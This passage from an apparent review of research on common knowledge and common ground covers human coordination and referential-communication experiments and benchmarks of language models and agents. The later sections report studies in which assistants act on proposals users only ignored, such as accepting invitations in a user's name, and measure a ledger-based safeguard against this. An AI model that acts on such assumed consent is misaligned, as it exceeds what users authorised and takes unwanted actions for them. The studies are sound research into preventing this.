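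Confusion could also explain part of the result. The messenger's third-level report is hard to follow, and confused players may choose more or less at random, which would also give a figure near 50 per cent. A loudspeaker announcement is easy to understand and may sound more official.

The same group's bystander experiment is better evidence that people think about the levels. *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility* (Jarrett, 2016) describes how more than 2,000 people, in groups of two or five, played stallholders earning \$1 a day. Sometimes the market manager needed one person's help, which cost the helper half a day's earnings. If nobody helped, everyone lost \$1.

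After a loudspeaker announcement, people in groups of five helped less than people in pairs. Participants helped more when they knew that the others had not heard about the problem. They helped less when the others had heard but didn't know that the participant had heard too. This is sensible, because others who think nobody else knows are likely to step in. A rule such as "act when something is public" would not produce these differences, so people must have used some information about who knew what.

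Most of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators. *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) provides support from another laboratory. In online games where a group had to reach a minimum total contribution, people gave more when that minimum was common knowledge, because they were less uncertain about what others would do. By age six, children could use common knowledge to coordinate.

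### What people infer from a public event

A public event could also make people act without thinking about other minds, just as corals release their eggs and sperm together by the full moon without having beliefs about one another. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) asked people directly what they infer.

Sixty people read stories about Edward and Sally. In one, the two are talking in their garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another, Edward sees the crash alone, and Sally's roommate calls to tell her that it happened and that Edward saw it. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs, ranging from "A car crash just happened" to a belief with six levels of knowing.

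When the crash was public, the average rating was 87.7 for the crash itself, 76.2 for the two-level belief, 74.1 for the four-level belief and 72.5 for the six-level belief. Most of the drop came at the first step. If people had checked each level separately and added a little doubt each time, their confidence should have fallen more at the later steps.

The researchers also wrote a thought with 18 levels, too long for anyone to follow, and asked which of three commentators was right. One said that Edward and Sally had the knowledge however many levels there were, one said they did not, and one said there was no way to tell. In the public version, 63.3 per cent chose the first commentator, compared with 23.3 per cent when only Sally knew about Edward. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards and a coffee spill. The corresponding figures were 89.5 per cent when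 the guards could see each other and 17.5 per cent when each saw the spill from behind a bookshelf.

This question is unusually close to Lewis's theory because it concerns what Edward has *reason* to believe, not what he thinks. The answers suggest that people see an open event as supporting any number of levels at once. But participants may have chosen the first commentator only because the whole thing felt obvious. They were also judging characters and had nothing to gain or lose, so we don't know whether they would have acted on these judgements.

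When neither guard knew that the other had seen the spill, participants rated the nested beliefs too high, at 30 to 36. An ideal observer would have given them the lowest rating. De Freitas and colleagues admit in a footnote that two of the three of them made the same kind of mistake while designing the study, until the third noticed.

### When private messages did better

Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, obtained a result that seems to contradict the loudspeaker experiments. Ninety students in Rome played 13 rounds of a game with a different random partner each time. Both players picked a number from 1 to 7. If x is a player's own number and m is the lower of the two, the player earned

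$$6 + m - (x - m)$$

Two players who both pick 7 earn 13 each, but someone who picks 7 while the other picks 1 earns only 1. Picking 1 guarantees 7. From round 4 onwards, the groups differed in how they received the advice to pick 7:

| How players received the advice | Players | Both picked 7, rounds 4 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 16 | 13.8% |
| On their own screen | 30 | 27.3% |
| On screen, then sent to the partner, who confirmed it | 26 | 52% |
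| Read aloud to the whole room | 18 | 28.8% |

The messages, which gave only two levels of knowledge, did much better than the public announcement. However, the experimenter read the advice aloud only once, while the messages appeared before every round. Round 4 gives a fairer comparison because the announcement was still fresh. In that round, about 80 per cent of the message group (roughly 21 of 26 players) picked 7, against about 60 per cent of the announcement group (roughly 11 of 18). With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance (chi-square about 2.1).

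Devetag and colleagues conclude from the players' forecasts that those who saw the advice only on their own screen believed everyone else had seen it too. This is another difficulty, because the experimenters controlled what players were told but not what they assumed about the others. Sending the advice and getting a confirmation may also have felt like making a promise, which would add more to the message than a level of knowledge.

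Devetag and colleagues describe experiments by Ananish Chaudhuri's group that made advice public in different ways. In a 2009 experiment with large groups, reading the advice aloud led to the best outcome. Handing it out in print led to the worst, even though everyone knew that everyone had the same sheet. In theory, both procedures create common knowledge, but a player can doubt whether the others read their sheets. In a later experiment with groups of five whose members changed every round, neither procedure was enough, and only a larger bonus produced good coordination. Making advice public therefore helps, but it doesn't remove the fear that someone will play safe.

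### Going to the canteen too early

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the view that people rely on public events comes from a game that has no public event. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, had 802 people play the "Canteen Dilemma", 680 of them online and the rest in university classes. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, the best result is to meet in the canteen. Both going to their offices is almost as good. If they go to different places, a player can lose up to \$9.21, and the online players began with \$10.

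Someone who arrives at 8:50 should worry, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00 and have to go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and be worrying. The same reasoning applies to each earlier arrival, back to the earliest bus, as in the electronic mail game. Always going to the office is the only plan that never separates two people who both follow it. It would have left each online player with \$9.80 after ten rounds, but the average player kept \$2.36.

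About half the players who arrived at 8:50 chose the canteen, as did about 90 per cent of those who arrived at 8:40 and an even higher share of those who arrived earlier. One level of shared knowledge was therefore almost enough to make people act as if it were common knowledge that they had arrived in time.

These choices may have been reasonable. If a player arrives at 8:40, her colleague arrives at either 8:30 or 8:50. A colleague who arrives at 8:30 almost certainly goes to the canteen, and one who arrives at 8:50 goes about half the time. The player will therefore find her colleague in the canteen about seven times in ten, so if she understood the whole argument and went to the office, she would usually be alone there.

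The players' answers after the game are better evidence of a misunderstanding. When asked what time they could have agreed on beforehand as safe, about three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4 per cent correctly said that no such time exists. Most players (89 per cent) also said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both were in time, though some may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

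Replacing knowledge with probability does not help them. If all the possible pairs of arrival times are equally likely, someone who arrives at 8:50 thinks the colleague has only a one-half chance of being in time. So however early the two actually arrive, it can be common p-belief that both are in time only if p is at most one half.

Bolander and colleagues explain the contrast with the butcher and baker by noting that those players read exactly what their partner did and did not know, while players in the canteen game had to work it out. That seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the loudspeaker experiments about ordinary life, where no messenger tells people what a partner doesn't know. People recognise a public event and correctly infer a great deal from it, but they also treat some situations as public when they are not.

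### Objects that only the listener can see

Conversation gives people much less time to think than these games do. In 2000, the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues put a set of shelves between two people. One person, the director, told the other, the listener, which objects to move. Some compartments had a back panel that hid their contents from the director, and the listener knew this.

One arrangement had three candles of different sizes, and only the listener could see the smallest. When the director asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the middle one. An eye tracker showed that listeners often looked first at the smallest one, and some reached for it. Keysar concluded that listeners begin with their own point of view, then use common ground to correct mistakes. In a 2003 follow-up, listeners themselves hid a roll of tape in a paper bag. When the director asked for "the tape",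 meaning a cassette, about seven in ten tried to move the bag at least once.

Critics replied that the hidden candle matched the words best, since it was the smallest. Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell removed this advantage in 2003. Their listeners saw two identical red triangles, one known to both people and one known only to the listener. When the speaker mentioned the red triangle, listeners favoured the shared one from the earliest moments, though the secret one still distracted them.

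Daphna Heller, Christopher Parisien and Suzanne Stevenson proposed in 2016 that listeners consider both points of view at once. If $\alpha$ is the weight a listener gives to what is shared, then the probability that the speaker means object o by the words w is

$$P(o \mid w) = \alpha\, P_{\text{shared}}(o \mid w) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{own}}(o \mid w)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7. With the candles, the shared view picks out the middle one and the listener's own view picks out the hidden one, so the hidden candle gets 0.3. With the triangles, the listener's own view is split equally between the two triangles, so the secret one gets only 0.15. The same listener would look twice as self-centred in Keysar's candle experiment, which makes it less surprising that the two designs led to opposite conclusions.

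Researchers still disagree about when listeners use what they know is shared. Dale Barr found in 2008 that listeners looked at shared objects before they heard a name, but once the word began, an object with a similar-sounding name distracted them as much when it was hidden from the speaker as when it was shared. Keysar has also argued that researchers should prefer a simpler explanation where one fits. A listener may look at a shared object because it is prominent or someone has just mentioned it, without considering what the speaker knows.

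### Shared, but how firmly?

In the formula, the weight can vary, but each object is either shared or not. In 2012, Sarah Brown-Schmidt tested whether objects can be shared to different degrees. Participants played a game with an experimenter who could not see some of their pieces, and they told her what those pieces were. Later, the experimenter used a phrase that could at first refer either to a piece both could see or to one they had told her about.

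Participants were more likely to consider the hidden piece if the experimenter had asked what it was. This effect depended only somewhat on whether she had then clearly shown that she understood the answer. Both results count against a simple division of information into shared and private, because participants had told her about the piece in every case.

The support for Walker's tags is weaker. In her model, the hearer's reply provides the evidence of hearing and understanding, so clear feedback should make a considerable difference, but the question that began the exchange had the larger effect. The question showed that the experimenter was interested and probably listening, which Walker would count as evidence of attention. But it may also have made the piece more memorable to the participant.

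William Horton and Richard Gerrig have argued for this kind of explanation more generally. On their view, people need no special record of common ground, because seeing a partner brings back memories connected with that partner through ordinary memory processes. Gegg-Harrison, Marsh and Tanenhaus found that speakers could use an object's category as a cue to remember whether a partner knows its name. For example, someone who learned all the birds' names with a partner and all the dogs' names alone need only remember "birds together". Shared experience was also important. These results suggest that the ability to retrieve what is shared matters for people, as it did for the agents in Walker's simulations.

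### Tags, probabilities or memory

None of these experiments shows what people store. Someone could look longer at one piece than another because they store an endorsement like Walker's, a probability, or a memory that comes to mind more or less easily. Storage could even be all-or-nothing. If each participant marks a piece as either shared or private, and a question from the partner makes them choose "shared" more often, the average over many participants will still look graded.

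An experiment could separate the possibilities by varying the evidence about a partner while keeping constant how often the participant encounters the information. Suppose a participant teaches a partner in another room nicknames for pictures of birds, mentioning each nickname five times. A light shows whether the partner's microphone is on. A confused partner speaks up half the time when it is on, but can't be heard when it is off, so silence then is not evidence of understanding. The microphone is on for one mention of some nicknames and for all five mentions of others, and the partner never speaks up. The participant also practises some of the nicknames alone.

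Later, the participant must identify each bird for the partner. A full description always earns 1 point. A nickname earns 4 points if the partner knows it and loses 8 if not, so it is worth using only when the probability of success is above 0.75. As in the earlier calculation about Bob's silence, an even chance rises to 2/3 after one informative silence, which is not enough, and to 32/33 after five, which is. The three accounts then predict different changes in how often participants use nicknames:

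| Change | Ranked tags | Probabilities | Memory strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five informative silences instead of one | No change | More nicknames | No change |
| Extra practice alone | No change | No change | More nicknames |

Participants could also bet on whether the partner knows every nickname in a list. Someone following the weakest link rule should bet as much on six equally well-supported nicknames as on one, while someone using probabilities should bet less on the longer list.

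The researcher would have to check afterwards that participants remembered the nicknames equally well whether the microphone had been on once or five times, since a listening partner might make them concentrate harder. Each participant would also need to make enough choices to be analysed individually, because the group average would show both effects if some people counted silences and others relied on memory.

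## How language models handle common ground

DeVault and Stone (2006) point out in *Scorekeeping in an Uncertain Language Game* that nobody has an utterance-by-utterance record of what each speaker believed about the other's beliefs. A program that models what two speakers mutually believe therefore can't be checked against such a record, the way a program that transcribes speech can be checked against a careful human transcript.

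In their example, two players, whom we'll call Ann and Bob, look at a screen showing several objects. Ann says, "the target is a diamond." She means a red rhombus, like the diamond on a playing card, but Bob thinks of a jewel and says "ok". At this point they have no mutual belief about the target's shape. When Ann adds that the diamond is red, Bob realises his mistake, because there is no red jewel.

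DeVault and Stone conclude that a system should represent what the speakers' actions have established, not what they mutually believe. They compare conversation to chess by email, where the moves determine the position even if both players misremember it. On this view, Ann added the rhombus to the context as soon as she spoke, and Bob was mistaken about the context.

This also makes it easier for Bob to allow for doubt. He can give the jewel a probability of 0.6 and the rhombus 0.4, and change his mind later. If he instead settles on the jewel and asks what is *mutually* believed, he must give the rhombus, which is the right answer, a probability of zero because he doesn't believe in it himself.

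The proposal reduces the measurement problem but does not remove it. Ann's "move" depends on what she meant by "diamond", which nobody recorded either, although her next remark usually reveals it.

### Marking common ground in recorded conversations

A careful listener's judgement can substitute for the missing record. In *Finding Common Ground*, Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to label four telephone calls between friends or relatives. For each statement, the annotators marked whether each speaker was certain it was true, thought it was possibly true, believed it was false, or expressed no belief about it. They then marked, separately for each speaker, whether the statement had just entered the common ground, was already there, or had been rejected.

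In one call, A asks, "So you've been leading the life of Reilly huh?" and B says no. The annotators mark that A thought it possible that B had been living an easy life, and that B rejected this. It then becomes common ground that B has not been living an easy life.

If one speaker is certain and the other is not, the common ground takes the weaker degree of belief. This resembles Walker's weakest link rule, but Markowska and colleagues grade how sure each speaker is of the statement, whereas Walker's three levels grade the evidence that the hearer has taken it up. An "uh huh" and a full paraphrase could therefore get the same labels from Markowska's annotators but different tags from Walker. The annotators also read ahead to see how the other person replied. An agent in the middle of a conversation can't do this, which is why Walker's agents begin with a hypothesis.

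Markowska and colleagues trained a language model, FLAN-T5, on three of the calls and tested it on the fourth. It classified up to 92 per cent of statements correctly when given the annotators' belief labels, but at most 79 per cent without them. About 79 per cent of the common-ground labels in the test call were "just entered", so a program that always gave this answer would have done about as well. *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (2024) used the same four calls to build Common-ToM, a benchmark for reasoning about other minds.

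Newer studies have looked for evidence beyond a listener's impression. In the MapTask recordings, one person describes a route to another whose map is slightly different. The first map may show two parked vans where the second shows only one. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) separately labels which landmark each person had in mind. GPT-5 chose the labels by reading the transcripts, with the maps limiting the possible answers, so *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) treats the findings only as suggestive.

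Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, then asked models that process both text and images whether the two people had the same landmark in mind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of five small models in preliminary tests:

| What the model received | Same landmark (9,435 cases) | Not yet settled (3,403) | Different landmarks (239) | All cases |
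|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 59.0 | 69.1 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Conversation and both maps | 82.2 | 52.3 | 45.6 | 73.7 |
| Conversation and follower's map | 87.2 | 41.9 | 25.5 | 74.3 |
| *Always answering "yes"* | *100* | *0* | *0* | *72.1* |

The maps improved the overall score mainly by making the model answer "yes" more often. Written descriptions of the maps had much the same effect, while blank images made the model answer "no". The model seems to have treated a landmark on both maps as one the speakers had already agreed on. But neither speaker can see the other's map, so the landmark is not a shared situation in Lewis's sense. Not all models show this bias, since the maps made one of the other four answer "yes" less often.

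Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, used toy blocks as a physical record. Three directors each saw one side of a structure and together told a builder how to make it. The researchers gave language models annotations of the group's speech, gestures and actions, and compared the predicted structure with the real one. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), the average scores for the final structure in nine groups were:

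- 0.67 for Qwen3-4B
- 0.47 for Llama-3.2-3B
- 0.37 for a simple rule-based tracker of common ground
- 0.25 for GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 filling in where it left out answers

The tracker assumes that people believe what they see, say and act on, and adds a belief to the common ground once two people accept it. It did better than GPT-5-mini, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence for these rules. GPT-5 had also been the best model, turn by turn, when the input contained only the builder's actions. The blocks show only what the builder did, so they would not show whether a director silently disagreed.

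### Asking each person separately

Questioning participants separately may reveal a silent disagreement. In an example from *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch", and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version of the software, but the engineer studies its modern successor, PyTorch. Asking each of them a multiple-choice question about which one to learn would expose the difference.

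Liu and colleagues had models write such questions after reading a conversation. To score the questions, they used artificial conversations with planted disagreements and had another model answer for each participant. The score, F1, combines the share of questions that were useful with the share of planted disagreements that the questions uncovered. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the nine models, at 49.5 per cent, compared with 32.2 per cent when it listed suspected disagreements instead of writing questions. A much smaller model trained for the task reached 51.8 per cent.

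These scores partly reflect missing information, since the conversations did not reveal everything the participants were assuming. In 18 real meetings, the trained model's questions also uncovered an average of 2.89 disagreements that participants confirmed they had not voiced. Their confirmation is more direct evidence than an annotator's guess, although a question can also prompt someone to form an opinion they didn't have during the meeting.

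### Agents that each see half the map

Researchers can test whether two artificial agents can solve a task together that each can solve alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Each model first worked alone with a full map, then alone with two incomplete maps that together showed the whole maze. Finally, two copies of the model each received one of the incomplete maps and had to agree on every move.

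Half the models solved the whole maze almost perfectly. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two maps, but nearly all did worse when they had to cooperate with a copy of themselves. The difficulty of combining maps therefore can't fully explain the drop during cooperation.

In one failure, a copy of grok-3 gave positions as row and column, while its partner, another copy, read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so agreeing on them did not reveal the mismatch. Two copies of one model are about as close as two reasoners can come to sharing Lewis's inductive standards, but these two still interpreted the same coordinates differently.

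OpenAI's o3 began by defining its notation, stating the starting position and asking for the missing information, while the weaker gpt-4.1-mini explained only its symbols. Across many conversations, pairs that took more of these steps tended to get closer to the goal. Letting a strong model begin before a weaker one took over also closed much of the performance gap, though the strong model may have helped by choosing good moves as well as by establishing common ground.

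HiddenBench tests groups of agents on 65 decisions. Each agent receives some shared information and a private clue (*Consilience*, 2026). *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that discussion improved the decisions of 15 models, but that agents did not reliably share what only they knew. Human groups have the same weakness, and spend more time on facts that everyone already has. Liu and colleagues improved agents' results on HiddenBench by adding their question-writing model. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (October 2026) still describes the problem as unsolved, and suggests that agents need to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret that of others.

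Models also have trouble building common ground with people. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 89 pairs match pictures of objects without obvious names over four rounds. Each partner could be a person or a model. People usually settle on short names for such objects, but the models could not develop and interpret descriptions smoothly. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) describes an earlier test in which five models did not shorten their descriptions over six rounds.

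### Has the user agreed?

Omar Shaikh and colleagues found in 2024 that language models did far less than people to establish common ground, for example by asking what someone meant. *Is That Clear?* (2026) still starts from this finding. Many assistants now remember earlier conversations and can send messages or buy things, so a mistaken assumption can lead to an unwanted action months later.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this with pairs of invented conversation histories. In both, the assistant proposes a standing arrangement. The user accepts it in one and changes the subject in the other. When the arrangement later becomes relevant, the assistant should act in the first case and ask in the second. It scores only if it gets both right, so always acting or always asking earns nothing. The results, as percentages of pairs,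 were:

| What the assistant had | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The full history | 9 | 14 | 3 | 7 |
| The best of four memory systems | 10 | 23 | 6 | 23 |

These are small, fast models, and larger ones may do better. But the user's reply was still in the history, so forgetting can't explain the low scores in the second row. When DeepSeek-Flash reasoned at length about a list of the proposals, it succeeded in 7 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 per cent when the list also showed whether the user had accepted each one.

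Memory systems can worsen the problem by removing the record of who made a proposal. In one case, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user ignored the suggestion and asked when her passport expired. The memory system recorded that she preferred such audiobooks, and all four models later acted on this. When two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored ignored proposals, they recorded 86 to 100 per cent of them as confirmed information or facts about the user.

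### When silence counts as consent

In another of Chen and colleagues' cases, a user says that she is free and that Marta from her painting class has invited her to an open house. The assistant says it will accept this invitation and, from now on, every other one that fits her calendar. The user replies by asking how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, she mentions that Kevin from work has invited her for birthday drinks on an evening when she is free.

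If the assistant's memory contains only "accepts invitations when free", it will tell Kevin yes. Walker's rules also imply at first that the user consents. Her acceptance of the offer starts as a hypothesis and rises to a default because she doesn't object. Her question about jeans gives no linguistic evidence that she even noticed the offer.

Without the default tag, the assistant could not tell its own suggestion from the user's instruction. With the tag, the assistant's designer can require linguistic evidence before it replies to anyone in the user's name. The assistant therefore asks her whether to accept Kevin's invitation and whether to do the same in future. If she says she never wanted this arrangement, her answer overrides the default, and the assistant can look for other invitations it accepted on the same basis.

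How much evidence to require depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose an unnecessary question costs the user 1 unit of annoyance and an unwanted acceptance costs 20. If p is the probability that she agreed to the arrangement, acting without asking is better only if

$$20(1-p) < 1, \quad\text{so}\quad p > 0.95$$

A user's silence hardly justifies that much confidence. Even the label "default" may be too strong, because a user who skims a long answer may not notice the offer.

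Real users often leave it unclear whether they have accepted a proposal. Chen and colleagues examined 395 proposals that assistants made in recorded chats. Users explicitly accepted 7 per cent, went along with 41 per cent without saying so, and ignored 24 per cent. They revised or rejected most of the rest. In a separate test, DeepSeek-Flash later acted on 43 per cent of the proposals that users had explicitly accepted, 31 per cent of those they had gone along with, and 31 per cent of those they had ignored. Walker's levels don't separate the last two groups either, since acceptance would be a default in both.

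### Systems that record the source or strength

Some recent systems store this kind of information explicitly. *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (2024) describes a system that keeps one list of propositions for which someone has offered evidence and another of facts that the group has accepted. If one person says that two blocks weigh 10 each and another answers "wait, let's see", the claim stays on the first list. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes a conventional program, not a neural network, that gives each fact in the common ground a probability and a level of prominence based on how recently it was added. These roughly correspond to Walker's endorsements and salience. *AI and World Models* presents the program to show that such a model can be built, not that it outperforms others.

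Chen and colleagues' Grounding Layer comes closer to handling the invitation example. After each conversation, a language model updates a ledger of arrangements. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, where it applies, the evidence from the conversation, and whether it is confirmed, limited in scope, pending, revised or rejected. The offer to accept all invitations would be recorded as pending, a status closer to Walker's hypothesis than to her default.

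Before a consequential action, the assistant's own model finds the relevant entry in the ledger, and fixed rules decide whether the assistant may act or must ask. If the rules allow the action, the system also searches the original conversation for anything the ledger missed. If the first check malfunctions, the action goes ahead, which seems to be the opposite of what a safeguard should do.

With the full history available, the Grounding Layer raised DeepSeek-Flash's score on the paired test from 6 to 56 per cent, and Qwen3.8-Flash's from 13 to 49 per cent. Actions without permission fell from 51 to 13 per cent for DeepSeek-Flash and from 53 to 12 per cent for Qwen3.8-Flash. To measure the ledger's contribution, Chen and colleagues compared the system with one that applied the same rules and searched the same conversations but kept no ledger. With one of the memory systems, the ledger raised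 DeepSeek-Flash's score from 27 to 44 per cent. Qwen3.8-Flash's score rose from 36 to 41 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues cite Clark and Schaefer, as well as Traum's early computational work, but not Walker, so the resemblance to her tags isn't evidence that she influenced them. The ledger's grades are also coarser than hers. It includes a quote from the user's reply as evidence, but a bare "okay" and a reply that spells out the whole arrangement can both count as confirmation.
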